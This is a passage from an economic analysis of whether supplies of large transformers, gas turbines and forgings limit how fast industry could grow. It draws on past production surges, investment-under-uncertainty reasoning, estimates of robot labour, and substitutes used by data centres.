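JSW is expanding its Muroran plant without adding another giant press. It will enlarge the equipment that remelts steel to purify it, add manipulators to speed up forging, and install an ultra-large lathe because it expects high demand for rotor shafts. It also plans to hire more workers and automate more of the plant, JAIF reports. According to The Shashi, the company is adding ¥10 billion to a ¥20 billion programme. The combined ¥30 billion is less than 40 percent of what it spent after 2007, before adjusting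 for inflation. JSW raised its sales and profit targets in July 2026.

Another Japanese firm, Daido Steel, has finished a line for heat-treating, machining and inspecting forged steel. The line is part of a ¥36 billion project, according to SteelOrbis' *Daido Steel completes new forged steel processing line* (September 2026). Daido makes smaller parts from special alloys, including aircraft engine parts, so the new line does little for buyers of reactor vessels.

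No forge in South Korea, China, France or the United States seems to have announced a new press of 14,000 tonnes or more in 2025 or 2026. South Korean and Chinese owners still have spare capacity on the presses they installed in the last boom. France plans six new EPR2 reactors, but Framatome's largest press, at Le Creusot in Burgundy, is rated at 11,300 tonnes. In the US, the engineering firm BWXT is commissioning equipment in Ohio to weld reactor rings with an electron beam. This would speed up vessel assembly, but the country would still be short of presses to forge the largest rings.

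## How fast makers expanded in the past

The second premise of the floor claim is that makers of heavy equipment cannot expand in less than several years. Japan Steel Works tripled its capacity for reactor forgings at a rate that implies doubling in about three years, and some makers of other heavy equipment have grown faster. But part of their growth came from factories that had been short of work, and few factories are now.

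### The gas turbine boom of 1998 to 2002

In the late 1990s the US opened its electricity markets to independent power companies, which liked gas turbines because gas-fired plants were cheap and quick to build. World turbine orders reportedly peaked at 108 GW in 2000 (POWER, 2025). Estimates of 2025 orders are about as high, at 100 to 110 GW. In the earlier boom buyers also paid reservation fees, and they tried to buy production slots from one another.

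The largest maker was GE, which spun off its power business as GE Vernova in 2024. GE reported that revenue at its Power Systems division doubled from $10.1 billion in 1999 to $20.2 billion in 2001, then reached $22.9 billion in 2002. Revenue is an imperfect measure of output because it includes servicing and depends on prices. But GE attributed $2.3 billion of the 2002 increase to volume and only $0.2 billion to price. Services across the whole company grew 13 percent in 2001 while Power Systems grew 36 percent, so the division's output of new machines probably grew faster than its revenue.

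In 2002 GE shipped 323 heavy-duty turbines, 244 of them from its factory in Greenville, South Carolina (GE (2003)). Its 2003 annual report gives 362 "large" gas turbines for the same year, perhaps using a wider definition. If the 323 machines averaged 150 megawatts, they totaled about 48 GW, more than twice what GE Vernova now makes in a year. The 2002 models were smaller and ran cooler than today's best, so their blades were easier to cast. Even so, GE reached that output with human workers and methods similar to today's.

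GE told shareholders that in the mid-1990s, before the boom, it had invested in its "F" turbine technology and acquired resources around the world, "even though hardly anyone was buying". Forecast International's *The Gas Turbine-Powered Electrical Power Generation Market* reports that output peaked in 1996, fell for two years and then grew strongly in 1999 and 2000. Other makers could therefore also meet the first part of the boom with plants that had been busier a few years earlier. GE's two-year doubling shows how fast a maker can fill and stretch its existing factories, which is probably faster than it can build new ones.

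GE's output growth also kept the queue fairly short. At the end of 2001 the division's backlog was $28.9 billion, or about 15 months of sales at the 2002 rate. GE Vernova's firm orders in mid-2026 would take more than two and a half years to build at its current rate.

Orders then fell as customers ran out of money. In December 2001, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GE foresees turbine order slowdown in 2003* (2001), GE's 20 largest turbine customers, who accounted for 70 percent of demand, asked to reschedule deliveries due over the next three years. Orders at GE Power Systems fell 42 percent in 2002, from $24.5 billion to $14.2 billion. Its factories worked through earlier orders for most of that year, shipping an average of 90 heavy-duty turbines a quarter, but shipped only 53 in the fourth quarter. Sales of large turbines fell from 362 in 2002 to 208 in 2003.

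GE's chief executive, Jeff Immelt, had said the company was ready for the division's income to drop by $500 million. In 2003 it fell by about $1.4 billion, or 14 cents a share. GE had forecast that turbine shipments would fall by 80 percent or more over two years, according to EE Power's *GE Power Systems to Cut 1000 Jobs*.

### China's generating equipment, 2002 to 2006

China is the clearest case of a country's heavy equipment industry growing quickly. Its National Bureau of Statistics recorded output of about 21 GW of generating equipment in 2002, 37 GW in 2003, 71 GW in 2004, 92 GW in 2005 and 117 GW in 2006. Most of this was steam turbines and generators for coal-fired power stations. Output grew about 5.5-fold in four years, a doubling time of 1.6 years (4 × ln 2 / ln 5.5). The figures are plausible because China's installed generating capacity grew by less than 20 GW in 2002 and by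 about 100 GW in 2006.

Each new generator needed a step-up transformer of at least the same rating, and China bought most of its transformers at home. Its makers' output of large step-up units must therefore have grown at a similar pace. China's surge is thus relevant to transformers as well as turbines, but less so to gas turbine blades, because steam turbines run at 600 degrees Celsius or less and don't need single-crystal castings.

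The surge was possible partly because severe power shortages led state-owned utilities to order everything they could get, and state banks lent them the money. Three large groups, based in Harbin, Shanghai and Sichuan, made most of the turbines. They had licensed foreign designs for units of 300 and 600 megawatts and could build the same machines repeatedly. They also bought many of their largest forgings abroad, because China had few presses that could make them.

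The makers had spare capacity at the start too, because the government had restricted new coal plants in the late 1990s. If they could have made about 42 GW in 2002, twice what they did make, then capacity grew only 2.8-fold in the next four years, a doubling time of 2.7 years. By 2004 they had surely used up their spare capacity, and output grew from 71 GW that year to 117 GW in 2006, which implies a similar doubling time of 2.8 years. Output rose only about 11 percent the next year, so demand may already have been levelling off by 2006, in which case the true doubling time could be shorter.

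### The Heavy Press Program

In the late 1940s the US Air Force wanted to press large aircraft parts out of single pieces of light metal instead of riveting many pieces together. Germany had done this during World War II with a press of about 33,000 US tons, which Soviet forces took to the Soviet Union. The strongest American press was rated at 18,000 tons. In 1950 the Air Force began the Heavy Press Program, which spent $279 million on ten presses and leased them to private companies. Four were forging presses, two of 50,000 tons and two of 35,000 tons. The other six were extrusion presses, which push metal through a shaped opening.

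The first of the giant forging presses started work in 1955, about five years after the decision to build them. That is a long time, but the presses were nearly three times as powerful as any the United States already had. Mesta and Loewy, which built the largest ones, worked at the same time, so the second press did not take another five years. The Air Force had planned 17 presses but cut the number to ten in 1953, when the Korean War was ending. The final number depended on the budget rather than on how fast the makers could work.

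The tonnage forged each year is hard to find, but the combined force of the largest presses gives a rough measure of capacity. In 1950 the US had around 51,000 tons of heavy forging presses, including two captured German machines of about 16,500 tons each. The Heavy Press Program added 170,000 tons, which raised the total 4.3-fold in five years, a doubling time of 2.4 years. These presses shape aluminium and titanium parts in dies and can't replace the slower presses that work 600-tonne steel ingots. But the two kinds of press were comparable in size, and making them took similar giant castings and forgings.

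### Wartime output

Some wartime surges were much faster. Denain and Rivière looked at several to estimate how fast robot production might grow, and three involve heavy metalwork. During the Second World War, US tank output grew about 4.5-fold a year, and Soviet tank output 1.9-fold. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, US and European output of artillery shells, which have forged steel bodies, has grown 1.7-fold a year.

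| Case | Before | After | Doubling time | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Power Systems revenue | $10.1 billion (1999) | $20.2 billion (2001) | 2 years | Earlier investment, room in existing plants |
| Chinese generating equipment | 21 GW (2002) | 117 GW (2006) | 1.6 years (about 2.7 without idle plant) | Licensed designs, state finance, imported forgings |
| US heavy forging presses, combined force | 51,000 tons (1950) | 221,000 tons (1955) | 2.4 years | Government money, German example |
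| US tanks, Second World War | – | – | under 6 months | Converted car factories |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | – | – | 13 months | War economy |
| US and European artillery shells | – | – | 16 months | Military orders |

The US tank figure is a poor guide to large transformers because tank production started from a small base and the government could turn car factories over to it. As a modern example of a fast conversion, Denain and Rivière cite Ford, which refitted a plant in Louisville, Kentucky, for electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. No comparable stock of factories could switch to 300-tonne transformers, because making them requires heavy cranes, large vacuum ovens and a high-voltage test bay. Shells are small and identical, so a maker can add lines for them much more easily than for large transformers.

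Synthetic rubber is a better test of how fast an industry can grow when there are no plants to convert. The US had almost no synthetic rubber industry before the war. Once production got going, output grew more than fourfold a year, partly because it started near zero. Building the industry still took four years and massive government funding.

### Why makers now hold back

Turbine makers have had a second slump since 2002. Turbomachinery International's *Global gas turbine orders could be down by 14% in 2018* reported that GE shipped 102 gas turbines in 2017 and expected to ship about 60 in 2018. The company cut 12,000 jobs and said it would "right-size" its factories for a world market that could be as low as 30 GW a year, less than a third of the 2000 peak. In October 2018 it announced a $23 billion writedown, mostly on the power business it had bought from the French firm Alstom three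 years earlier, according to abhayterminal's *Gas Turbines*, a student's investment blog.

Richard Voorberg, who runs Siemens Energy in North America, said in February 2025 that gas turbines "were dead in 2022–2023", according to POWER magazine. GE Vernova was making 48 turbines a year when it began its current expansion, about a seventh as many as GE shipped in 2002. The new machines are much bigger, but GE's factories and suppliers had also shrunk.

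A maker that remembers this has a good reason to wait, even when a new plant looks profitable. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck make this argument in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that can build now or later holds something like a financial option, and it gives up that option when it builds, because it can't get back the money it spends on a specialised factory. Waiting costs it some profit but lets it learn whether demand will last.

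Suppose a plant costs $100 million, can be built at once, and earns $20 million in its first year. After that, it earns $20 million a year if the boom continues or $4 million a year if orders collapse. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the company discounts future money at 10 percent a year.

- If it builds now, it earns $20 million immediately and then an average of $12 million a year, which is worth $120 million today. After the cost of the plant, it gains $40 million.
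- If it waits a year, it builds only if the boom continues. The plant is then worth $220 million, for a gain of $120 million. Discounted by a year and multiplied by the one-half chance, that is worth about $55 million today.

The company should wait even though the plant would make money on average. With these numbers, building now is profitable on average if the boom has more than a 25 percent chance of lasting, but it is better than waiting only if the chance is above about 79 percent. If the company were sure the boom would last, it would build immediately, because waiting would only cost it a year's profit.

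Contracts can change the decision. In the example, the company would build now if its customers agreed to pay it at least $32 million in a slump. GE had some protection of this kind from termination fees, which came to $0.9 billion in 2002 and $0.6 billion in 2003 after costs. It expected the fees to cover what it had spent on the cancelled contracts and at least part of the lost profit. But such fees don't pay for a factory that then stands half empty for ten years. Today's deposits reduce the risk for slots up to about 2031, but a plant that opens in 2029 needs orders well beyond then.

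Fear of another slump explains the absence of entirely new turbine factories better than it explains the modest scale of expansion inside existing ones. Mitsubishi's plan to double its capacity for large turbines could add nearly three times its cost in yearly sales. At the 18.8 percent margin that GE Vernova's power business reported, it would pay for itself in under two years. A maker doesn't need much confidence in long-term demand to make that investment, and Mitsubishi chose to make it after at first preferring what abhayterminal calls a "lean approach". Shortages of castings and forgings probably help explain why makers haven't expanded existing factories more. Makers may also be in no hurry to end a shortage that has raised their margins, since three companies supply most of the market and all three are sold out for years.

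### Would assured demand bring the fast rates back?

Output kept rising quickly for as long as buyers kept ordering, which is the strongest evidence that fast growth would continue. Denain and Rivière also conclude from their wartime cases that the faster rates can last for years if the demand is real. Makers would have much less reason to delay expanding in an economy that kept doubling. The techniques are not new, since GE has shipped more than 300 heavy-duty turbines in a year and Chinese makers have built enough steam turbines to add 100 GW to a grid in a year.

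However, the past surges would be harder to repeat because GE and the Chinese makers started with spare capacity, while today's turbine makers are sold out. Some transformer plants could still make more if they found workers, but that would probably cover at most the first part of a surge. After that, makers would have to build new plants, and the Chinese figures from 2004 to 2006 are the best guide to how fast they can do it.

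Proven designs to copy would be much easier to find. GE built its F-class turbine in large numbers, and the model still sells. Scott Strazik, GE Vernova's chief executive, told investors that simple F-class plants are in demand and "easier for us to make" than the newest models. Makers that stopped pursuing higher efficiency could repeat a few proven machines, as China did with its 600-megawatt units. Large transformers are the exception because each one is still designed for its site, but there is no physical reason buyers couldn't accept standard sizes.

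The most serious difference between these past expansions and a worldwide doubling is in the suppliers. China's turbine makers could buy rotor forgings from Japan because China was one customer in a larger world market, and GE could share foundries with a jet engine industry that slumped after September 2001. If the whole world tried to double its heavy equipment at once, there would be no outside market to buy from. Steel mills, foundries, forges and machine-tool makers would all have to grow as fast as the factories they supply, and the slowest of them would limit how fast equipment output could grow.

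For makers with full factories and human workers, these cases support a doubling time of roughly two and a half to three years. That is much shorter than the six or seven years implied by the turbine makers' present plans, but well over the one year that Binder and Forethought estimate for an economy run by robots. The historical estimate rests on only a few cases. It depends most on the Chinese one, which lasted only four years and did not require all of the makers' suppliers to expand.

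## What robot labour would and would not speed up

The makers that doubled their output every two and a half to three years did it with human workers. The third premise of the floor claim is that robots would not have made them faster. This premise would be wrong if a shortage of workers was the main limit on how fast makers could grow, and some of them say it is.

### Shortages of skilled workers

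HD Hyundai Electric, a South Korean transformer maker, told securities analysts that labour was the biggest bottleneck to expanding, the newspaper Herald Business reported in January 2026. The company said a skilled worker needs about ten years of training and experience, so investment alone would not raise output much. Its factories ran at 93 percent of capacity in the third quarter of 2025, and those of its rival Hyosung Heavy Industries at 104 percent.

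Ten years is far longer than the six to eight months that NIAC gives for new transformer workers in the US. The shorter figure probably describes a worker who can follow instructions on the assembly floor, and the longer one a winder whom a maker would trust with a coil unlike any it has made before. At Virginia Transformer's plant in Roanoke, new employees get a three-month introduction, "and after that, it's still learn, learn, learn", a supervisor told Behr (2022) in *How a transformer shortage threatens the grid*.

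Makers can't easily fix a shortage of experienced workers by hiring. HD Hyundai Electric asks applicants for at least a year of related work, and an industry source told Herald Business that makers avoid mass hiring because they can't put beginners straight to work. HD Hyundai Electric and Hyosung, both South Korean, rehire retired workers, and Hyosung also brings staff from its factories in India and the US to South Korea for training. In 2025 Hyosung hired permanent production workers for the first time in ten years, which suggests that the earlier slump partly caused the shortage.

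Behr put the US transformer workforce at about 15,000 in 2022 and reported that high schools did not teach welding, coil winding or transformer testing to the standard makers needed. That year, two utility associations asked the government for $220 million in wage subsidies so factories could hire enough people to run around the clock. Some plants were evidently idle at night, and robots could have run them then without any new buildings.

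Engineers are scarce too. Eva Gonzalez Isla of BloombergNEF told pv magazine that the time needed to train them limits expansion, because makers often have to design a transformer for a single project. Prabhat Jain, who owns Virginia Transformer, told Transformer Technology that quality had stopped improving with the workers he could find and the training they could absorb. He now wants one engineer or technician on the floor for every five workers.

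Even so, makers are hiring quickly. Virginia Transformer grew from 450 employees in Virginia in July 2022 to 1,200 in 2026, according to Potomac Local. At that rate, its workforce there doubles in a little under three years. GE Vernova is adding 175 people to the 630 at its transformer plant in Shreveport, Louisiana, according to T&D World's *Grid Equipment Crunch*. Siemens Energy plans to hire more than 1,500 people in the US to make grid equipment and gas turbines, according to Assembly Magazine.

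Howmet, one of the three companies that cast most turbine blades, made about 1,500 net hires in 2025, according to MarketBeat (2026). The division that makes its blades added about 520 more in the third quarter of 2026. Howmet's gas turbine revenue that quarter was 45 percent higher than a year earlier, and the company expects to double its 2025 gas turbine sales within three years, according to Howmet Aerospace's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Some of that growth comes from taking customers from competitors, and some may come from higher prices. But a shortage of people has clearly not stopped the company from expanding.

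A lack of orders probably limits forges more than a lack of workers does. Japan Steel Works plans to hire, but the owners of the largest presses could make about three times as many reactor sets as the world now orders.

### Automation already in use

Robots already stack transformer cores. A crew of up to eight people can take up to 400 hours to stack a 120-tonne core of 4,000 layers, according to Engineering Update's *At the core of transformer production*. A gantry robot from the Swiss firm Güdel and the machine builder Heinrich Georg does it in just over 100 hours and places each sheet to within half a millimetre. These figures appear to come from the companies selling the machine.

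If the 400 hours are continuous work, or nearly 17 days, the robot saves about 12 days, roughly a tenth of the time a large unit spends in the factory. But it could save no time overall, because other workers wind the coils while the crew stacks the core, and a core finished early has to wait if the coils are late. The robot still frees as many as eight people for other work.

Automation has gone further for small transformers. Ringier Metalworking's *Cost-efficient lamination cutting and stacking* (2020) describes machines that cut and stack cores without manual work, for units of up to 10 megavolt-amperes. Transformers usually count as large from 100 megavolt-amperes.

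Winding large coils still depends heavily on people. At Roanoke in 2022, Behr watched assemblers set spacers between the wires by hand and tie bundles with nylon string. A transformer can contain nine miles of copper or more, according to the host of KIOS's *The crafters powering the AI boom* (2026), summarising an article by Wall Street Journal reporter Jennifer Hiller. Workers told Hiller the job did not suit everyone because it required following the engineering plans exactly.

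Custom designs make this work hard to automate. An ordinary industrial robot repeats one set of movements, and programming it is worthwhile when it will make thousands of identical parts. A plant that makes 57 large transformers a year, nearly all different, would have to reprogram it for almost every one. Some of that variety may be unnecessary. Kaufmann Electric, a German substation builder, told pv magazine that it now uses one transformer design for about 80 percent of its projects. The largest grid transformers are probably harder to standardise.

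The robots in the floor claim are different because they are supposed to do whatever a person can. Such a robot could read a new drawing and adjust, and once one had learned to wind coils, its maker could copy the skill to all the others. The skill would be hard to teach because a damaged strand may not cause a failure for years, so a robot could make the same mistake in many transformers before anyone noticed.

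Automation World's *Automation And Robotics Will Not Solve Your Workforce Problem*, an opinion piece from November 2026, argues that automation moves a labour shortage instead of ending it, because factories then need people to maintain the machines. That is a reasonable worry for the next few years, but it doesn't apply to an economy where robots can also do the maintenance.

Automation is raising output in gas turbine factories. GE Vernova's Scott Strazik told investors in March 2026 that new machines were taking over "dull and dirty work" that skilled workers used to do. He thought his teams were underestimating how much faster the factories would become, and he agreed with an analyst that automation could provide room to grow without new capacity (GE Vernova, 2026). The company's financial forecasts include very little of this gain.

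### Four kinds of limit

A manufacturer may be unable to produce more because it lacks workers or specialised factory machines, because its physical processes take a fixed time, or because its owner has decided not to invest. Robots affect each of these limits differently.

| | Hands | Physical process time | Scarce factory machines | Owner's decision to invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | Design, winding, stacking, assembly | Drying, oil soaking and tests, about 3 weeks | Ovens, test bays, winding machines | New plants, mostly with orders in hand |
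| Gas turbines | Blade finishing, inspection, assembly | Drying blade moulds, a week or more; casting and heat treatment, 2–3 days | Casting furnaces, machine tools | Bigger output from existing plants |
| Large forgings | Inspection, setting up machines | Heating and cooling, 2–3 months | Furnaces, large lathes, presses | Waiting for firm reactor orders |
| What robots could change | Nearly all of it | Nothing for a single unit | Depends on whether robots can make them | Only indirectly |

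As with Saville's 72-hour blade cycle, a long process step limits the output of one oven or furnace but not how many a maker can have. The number needed is

ovens = units per year × days per unit ÷ 365

Process time matters mostly because it increases the number of machines a maker has to buy. If each transformer spends six days in the oven, one oven can dry about 60 a year, so a plant needs ten ovens to make 600. A large forging spends about ten weeks in furnaces, counting reheating and heat treatment, so each furnace place can handle about five a year, and a forge needs ten places to make 50. Process time also delays the first unit from a new plant by a few weeks for a transformer and two or three months for a forging.

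Robots might also make owners a little less cautious about expanding. A maker that hires people has to train them for years and may then have to dismiss them in a slump, whereas it could sell robots to another industry. It would still struggle to find another use for a 500-kilovolt test bay.

### How labour's share limits the gain

Suppose labour accounts for a share h of the time a job takes, and robots do that part r times as fast. If the rest takes as long as before, the total time falls to

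(1 − h) + h/r

of what it was. With h = 60 percent and r = 5, that is 0.4 + 0.12, or 52 percent. These values are only illustrative. Even infinitely fast robots could not bring the total below 40 percent. Computer scientists know the formula as Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up.

Labour's share often matters more than the robots' speed. In the example, doubling the robots' speed, r, to 10 lowers the total from 52 to 46 percent, while raising labour's share, h, to 80 percent lowers it to 36 percent.

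A large transformer spends roughly 16 weeks in the factory, about three of them drying, soaking or on test, so the share h is about 80 percent. At r = 5, the 16 weeks would shrink to about six. Robots wouldn't have to move five times as fast as people to achieve this, because they could work around the clock. A crew works 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so robots working nonstop at human speed would do the same work 4.2 times as fast.

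Large forgings would gain much less. Their steps add up to about 32 weeks, of which testing and inspection, the most labour-intensive part, takes about six and a half. That puts h at 20 percent, so robots five times as fast would cut the total only to 84 percent of its current length. Machining takes another 15 weeks, but a robot wouldn't make the lathe cut steel faster. If a third of the machining time were spent setting up the work, h would be about 35 percent and the total would fall to 72 percent. Much of this limit also applies to gas turbines, because their rotor forgings take six to twelve months to arrive.

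A shorter build time also means more output from the same factory. If a transformer occupied an assembly bay for six weeks instead of 16, the bay could turn out 2.7 times as many a year. But a plant already using its ovens and test bays at full capacity, as Siemens Energy's in Charlotte may be, would need more of both to finish the extra transformers.

### Building a new factory

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial cars in eight months, according to Denain and Rivière. The often-quoted figure of 168 days seems to count only working days, which would also come to about eight months. Denain and Rivière say new factories in China more often take 10 to 12 months, which is still at most half the usual time in the West. Physical limits such as the time concrete takes to set are the same in both places, so they can't explain the gap.

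A transformer factory is harder to build quickly than a car factory. Hitachi Energy expects its South Boston factory to take at least 24 months from groundbreaking, on 29 June 2026 (Office of Rep. John McGuire, 2026), to first production. That is three times as long as Tesla took, even though Hitachi Energy had already ordered key construction equipment by early 2026 (Virginia Business). Car makers can buy presses and welding robots from suppliers that make many of them, and they don't need each customer's approval before selling a car.

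Robots would help with construction. Denain and Rivière estimate that a Tesla-size factory takes about 2,000 people to build, and skilled building workers are scarce. In a US government survey cited in POWER's *Bridging the Gap*, 89 percent of construction employers working on power lines and energy storage had at least some difficulty finding qualified people. Factory projects compete for some of the same workers, such as electricians.

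Faster construction may not make the factory open sooner, though. A maker can order machines while the building goes up, so the opening date depends on whichever takes longer. The table uses illustrative figures of 18 months for the building, 24 months for the machines (the low end of the range Bruno Melles of Hitachi Energy gave) and a year for commissioning and customer approval.

| Case | Building | Machines | Commissioning and approval | Total |
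|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | 18 months | 24 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| Robots build five times as fast | 4 months | 24 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| Robots also cut machine delivery to a third | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months | 20 months |
| Robots also halve commissioning and approval | 4 months | 8 months | 6 months | 14 months |

So the third premise depends heavily on whether robots can also make the special machines. Many are large but not exotic. A drying oven is a steel chamber with heaters and vacuum pumps. Güdel's stacking robot consists of a frame, a bridge, grippers, gearboxes and controls, which a well-equipped machine shop could learn to make. Robots could also staff more workshops at the companies that make these machines, shortening their order queues.

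Machines that need other very large machines to make them are harder to replace. Machining the cast-iron bed of a giant lathe takes equipment of similar size, and a forging press needs heavy castings and forgings of its own. Few plants can make these parts, and extra robot labour could not simply replace those plants. But a large machine tool lasts for decades and can make parts for many others, so a small stock could still multiply.

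Technical knowledge is another obstacle. Howmet's chief executive, John Plant, said his company's ability to make blades had taken "years, if not decades" to achieve, and that the capacity it is about to add for GE will take two years to install. He has a reason to stress how hard Howmet is to copy, since GE has announced that it is buying Consolidated Precision Products, a rival foundry. Howmet can use its own methods at every new plant it opens. A rival would have to license those methods or work them out for itself, whether it employed people or robots.

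Once a factory is finished, buyers still have to trust it. The U.S. Department of Energy's study of large power transformers lists prequalification of manufacturers as a step before bidding and production. Robots could build trial units sooner and test them day and night, but they could not produce a ten-year service record any faster. Buyers have some choice over how long a record they require. A utility that urgently needed a transformer might accept one from a new plant after factory tests alone, whereas a nuclear regulator would probably be less flexible about a reactor vessel.

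## Substitutes for the scarce machines

Buyers who can't get a large gas turbine before 2031 are buying other machines. Most of these buyers build AI data centres, where each year of delay can cost billions of dollars. Their purchases test the first premise of the floor claim, that a growing industry needs large transformers, gas turbines and large forgings in proportion to its size.

### Power without large gas turbines

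Many data centre developers now put power plants on their own sites, "behind the meter", where the utility does not supply the electricity. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, which analyses permits, company filings and satellite images, found 59 such data centres in the US with about 90 GW planned, but only about 2 GW was running by mid-2026. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports 2 GW running and 114 GW planned worldwide as of March.

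Orders are better evidence than plans. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for AI sites, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the data behind that count, and they say some buyers have ordered turbines without a site for them. But even half of 75 GW would be more than half of what the world's gas turbine makers can build in a year. Heavy-duty turbines are planned for only one of the projects Thomas reviewed.

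| Maker | Equipment | Capacity in Thomas's permits | Typical unit | Planned yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar | Piston engines, small turbines | 8.8 GW | 2 MW engines, 16.5–38 MW turbines | Large engines to nearly 3 times 2024 |
| GE Vernova | Aeroderivative turbines | 8.6 GW | 35–47 MW | 30 GW of all turbines in 2030 |
| Bloom Energy | Fuel cells | 3.9 GW | – | 1 GW, rising to 2 GW by end of 2026 |
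| INNIO Jenbacher | Piston engines | 2.8 GW | 3.3–4.5 MW | 3.5 GW in 2025, about 10 GW by 2030 |
| ProEnergy | Converted jet engines | 1.1 GW | 50 MW | – |

Aeroderivative turbines are the closest substitute for heavy-duty gas turbines. GE Vernova took orders for 61 of them in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 52 heavy-duty machines, according to Turbomachinery Magazine. The company says a crew can install its trailer-mounted model in 14 days. On its own, an aeroderivative turns about 40 percent of the energy in its gas into electricity. A large turbine whose exhaust heat also drives a steam turbine converts a little over 60 percent, so the smaller machine burns about 50 percent more gas for the same output. Scott Strazik, chief executive of GE Vernova, which sells both kinds, described small units as a bridge, "even if those bridges are economically less efficient", according to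 S&P Global (2025). He expected some of them to run almost constantly for five years and heavy-duty turbines to follow.

Buyers now face long queues for new turbines of every size. Holbrook and colleagues say the first free slots are after 2030. Some buyers resell their places in the queue. In one public deal, the new buyer paid 16 percent more than the original price, or 46 percent more with all costs included.

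Converted jet engines don't need the foundries because their blades were cast years ago. ProEnergy overhauls engines from Boeing 747s and repackages them as 50 MW generators. Thomas cites a US government estimate that engines on stored military aircraft could supply up to 40 GW, though their condition is uncertain. He expects airlines and other owners to retire about 1,000 more engines over the next decade. Even at 50 MW each, those would add 5 GW a year, less than a tenth of what turbine makers can build.

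Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet and has never sold a power product, plans to sell new turbines based on its own engine. The developer Crusoe ordered 29 of them in December 2025 for $1.25 billion, with first deliveries due in 2027. That is about $1,000 per kilowatt, compared with the $600 that Wood Mackenzie forecast for gas turbines generally. Baker Hughes will supply the generators, according to Boom Supersonic's *Baker Hughes Secures 1.21 Gigawatt Generator Order* (2026).

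Piston engines, like those in trucks and ships, do the same job in units of 0.5 to 20 megawatts and need no single-crystal blades. VoltaGrid, which sells power to data centres, is installing 620 Jenbacher engines totalling 2.58 GW at one Texas campus. In January 2026, a developer ordered 2 GW of Caterpillar engines for a campus in West Virginia, with delivery between September 2026 and August 2027, a wait of 8 to 19 months. Nobody has run so many of these engines on one site before. VoltaGrid ordered another 300 Jenbachers in February for delivery by 2028, according to Megaproject (2026).

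The fuel penalty is larger for smaller engines. According to Industry USA, the Finnish maker Wärtsilä is supplying a 790-megawatt plant in Texas with engines that use around 6,800 kilojoules of fuel per kilowatt-hour, which works out to about 53 percent efficiency. Smaller engines reach roughly 45 percent. Engines also need more upkeep. Caterpillar's schedule calls for overhauling the cylinder heads every two and a half years on an engine that runs 8,000 hours a year.

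A fuel cell makes electricity from gas without burning it. Oxygen passes through a hot ceramic sheet and reacts with the fuel on the other side, so the cell needs no blades or heavy shafts. Bloom's 3.9 GW of permitted capacity is about two years of output at its planned rate of 2 GW a year. Fuel cells respond slowly to sudden changes in demand, so they need supercapacitors, which store and release energy quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that one 2.45 GW project in New Mexico would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, and the largest precedent they found is 58 MW.

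Solar panels with batteries avoid the need for gas. Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run a small data centre in Nevada on 12 megawatts of panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported 99.2 percent availability over seven months, compared with about 99.93 percent for the average US grid connection. A site would need 5.6 gigawatts of panels to supply 1 gigawatt around the clock, assuming the 18 percent average output that NIAC uses for solar farms. It would also need about 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to cover 16 hours without much sun, and more for cloudy weeks.

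The world installed roughly 600 GW of solar panels in 2024. At a capacity factor of 18 percent, they produce an average of 108 GW, more than the 60 to 70 GW of gas turbines that makers can build in a year. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that turbine supply limits how fast industry could double, although making so many panels and batteries also reduces growth.

An off-grid solar site may also produce too little current during a short circuit to trip its breakers. Spinning generators deliver five to ten times their normal current in a short circuit, while solar and battery electronics deliver only about 1.2 to 2 times theirs. The usual remedy is a synchronous condenser, a generator-like machine that spins without producing power. It has a heavy steel rotor, so the site again needs forgings, though not giant ones.

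### Ways round the custom transformer

Suppliers already sell standard transformers, groups of smaller units and refurbished units. Kaufmann Electric uses one design for most of its substations. A maker that repeats a design saves most of the two to four months of engineering and could also build cores and coils before it has a buyer. The buyer may have to accept slightly higher losses than with a custom unit. A standard design shortens the queue only if it lets the factory make more units.

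Several small transformers can share the load of a large one if their voltages and electrical resistance to changing current match. They need more material. If a designer makes every dimension of a transformer k times as large, the core carries k² times the magnetic flux and the windings carry k² times the current, so the power rating rises as k⁴. The weight rises only as k³. So

weight ∝ rating^0.75

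A buyer can replace one large transformer with several smaller ones from plants that make medium-size units, such as Hitachi Energy's in South Boston, where the wait is about 80 weeks instead of up to four years. Two half-size units weigh 2 × 0.5^0.75 = 1.19 times as much as one full-size unit, and four quarter-size units weigh 1.41 times as much. Energy losses rise by about the same factors. Using smaller units works less well at 500 kilovolts, because even a small transformer needs thick insulation and tall bushings at that voltage.

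Refurbishing an old transformer usually means replacing its windings and insulation and keeping the tank and core, which saves core steel. But a grid of constant size retires only about a fortieth of its transformers each year, so in an economy doubling every year, refurbished units could supply at most a fortieth of the transformers the grid had to add.

Generating power beside the load removes the need for large transformers, because the power does not travel over long lines. A site with its own engines can distribute power at 13.8 kilovolts, which many such generators produce directly. But one gigawatt at that voltage is a current of about 42,000 amperes, and the largest ordinary switchgear carries about 4,000, so a one-gigawatt site has to split into at least 11 separate blocks.

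Solid-state transformers are still prototypes. They use power chips to switch the current thousands of times a second, instead of the grid's 60. A transformer needs less core for the same voltage when the field alternates faster, so it can use a small core without grain-oriented steel. GE Vernova is developing early prototypes with large data-centre companies and expects the first orders as soon as 2027, according to Turbomachinery Magazine. Designs for data centres generally handle a few megawatts, so they would replace the medium-voltage units near the servers rather than a 400-megavolt-ampere unit at a power station.

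### Reactors without the largest forgings

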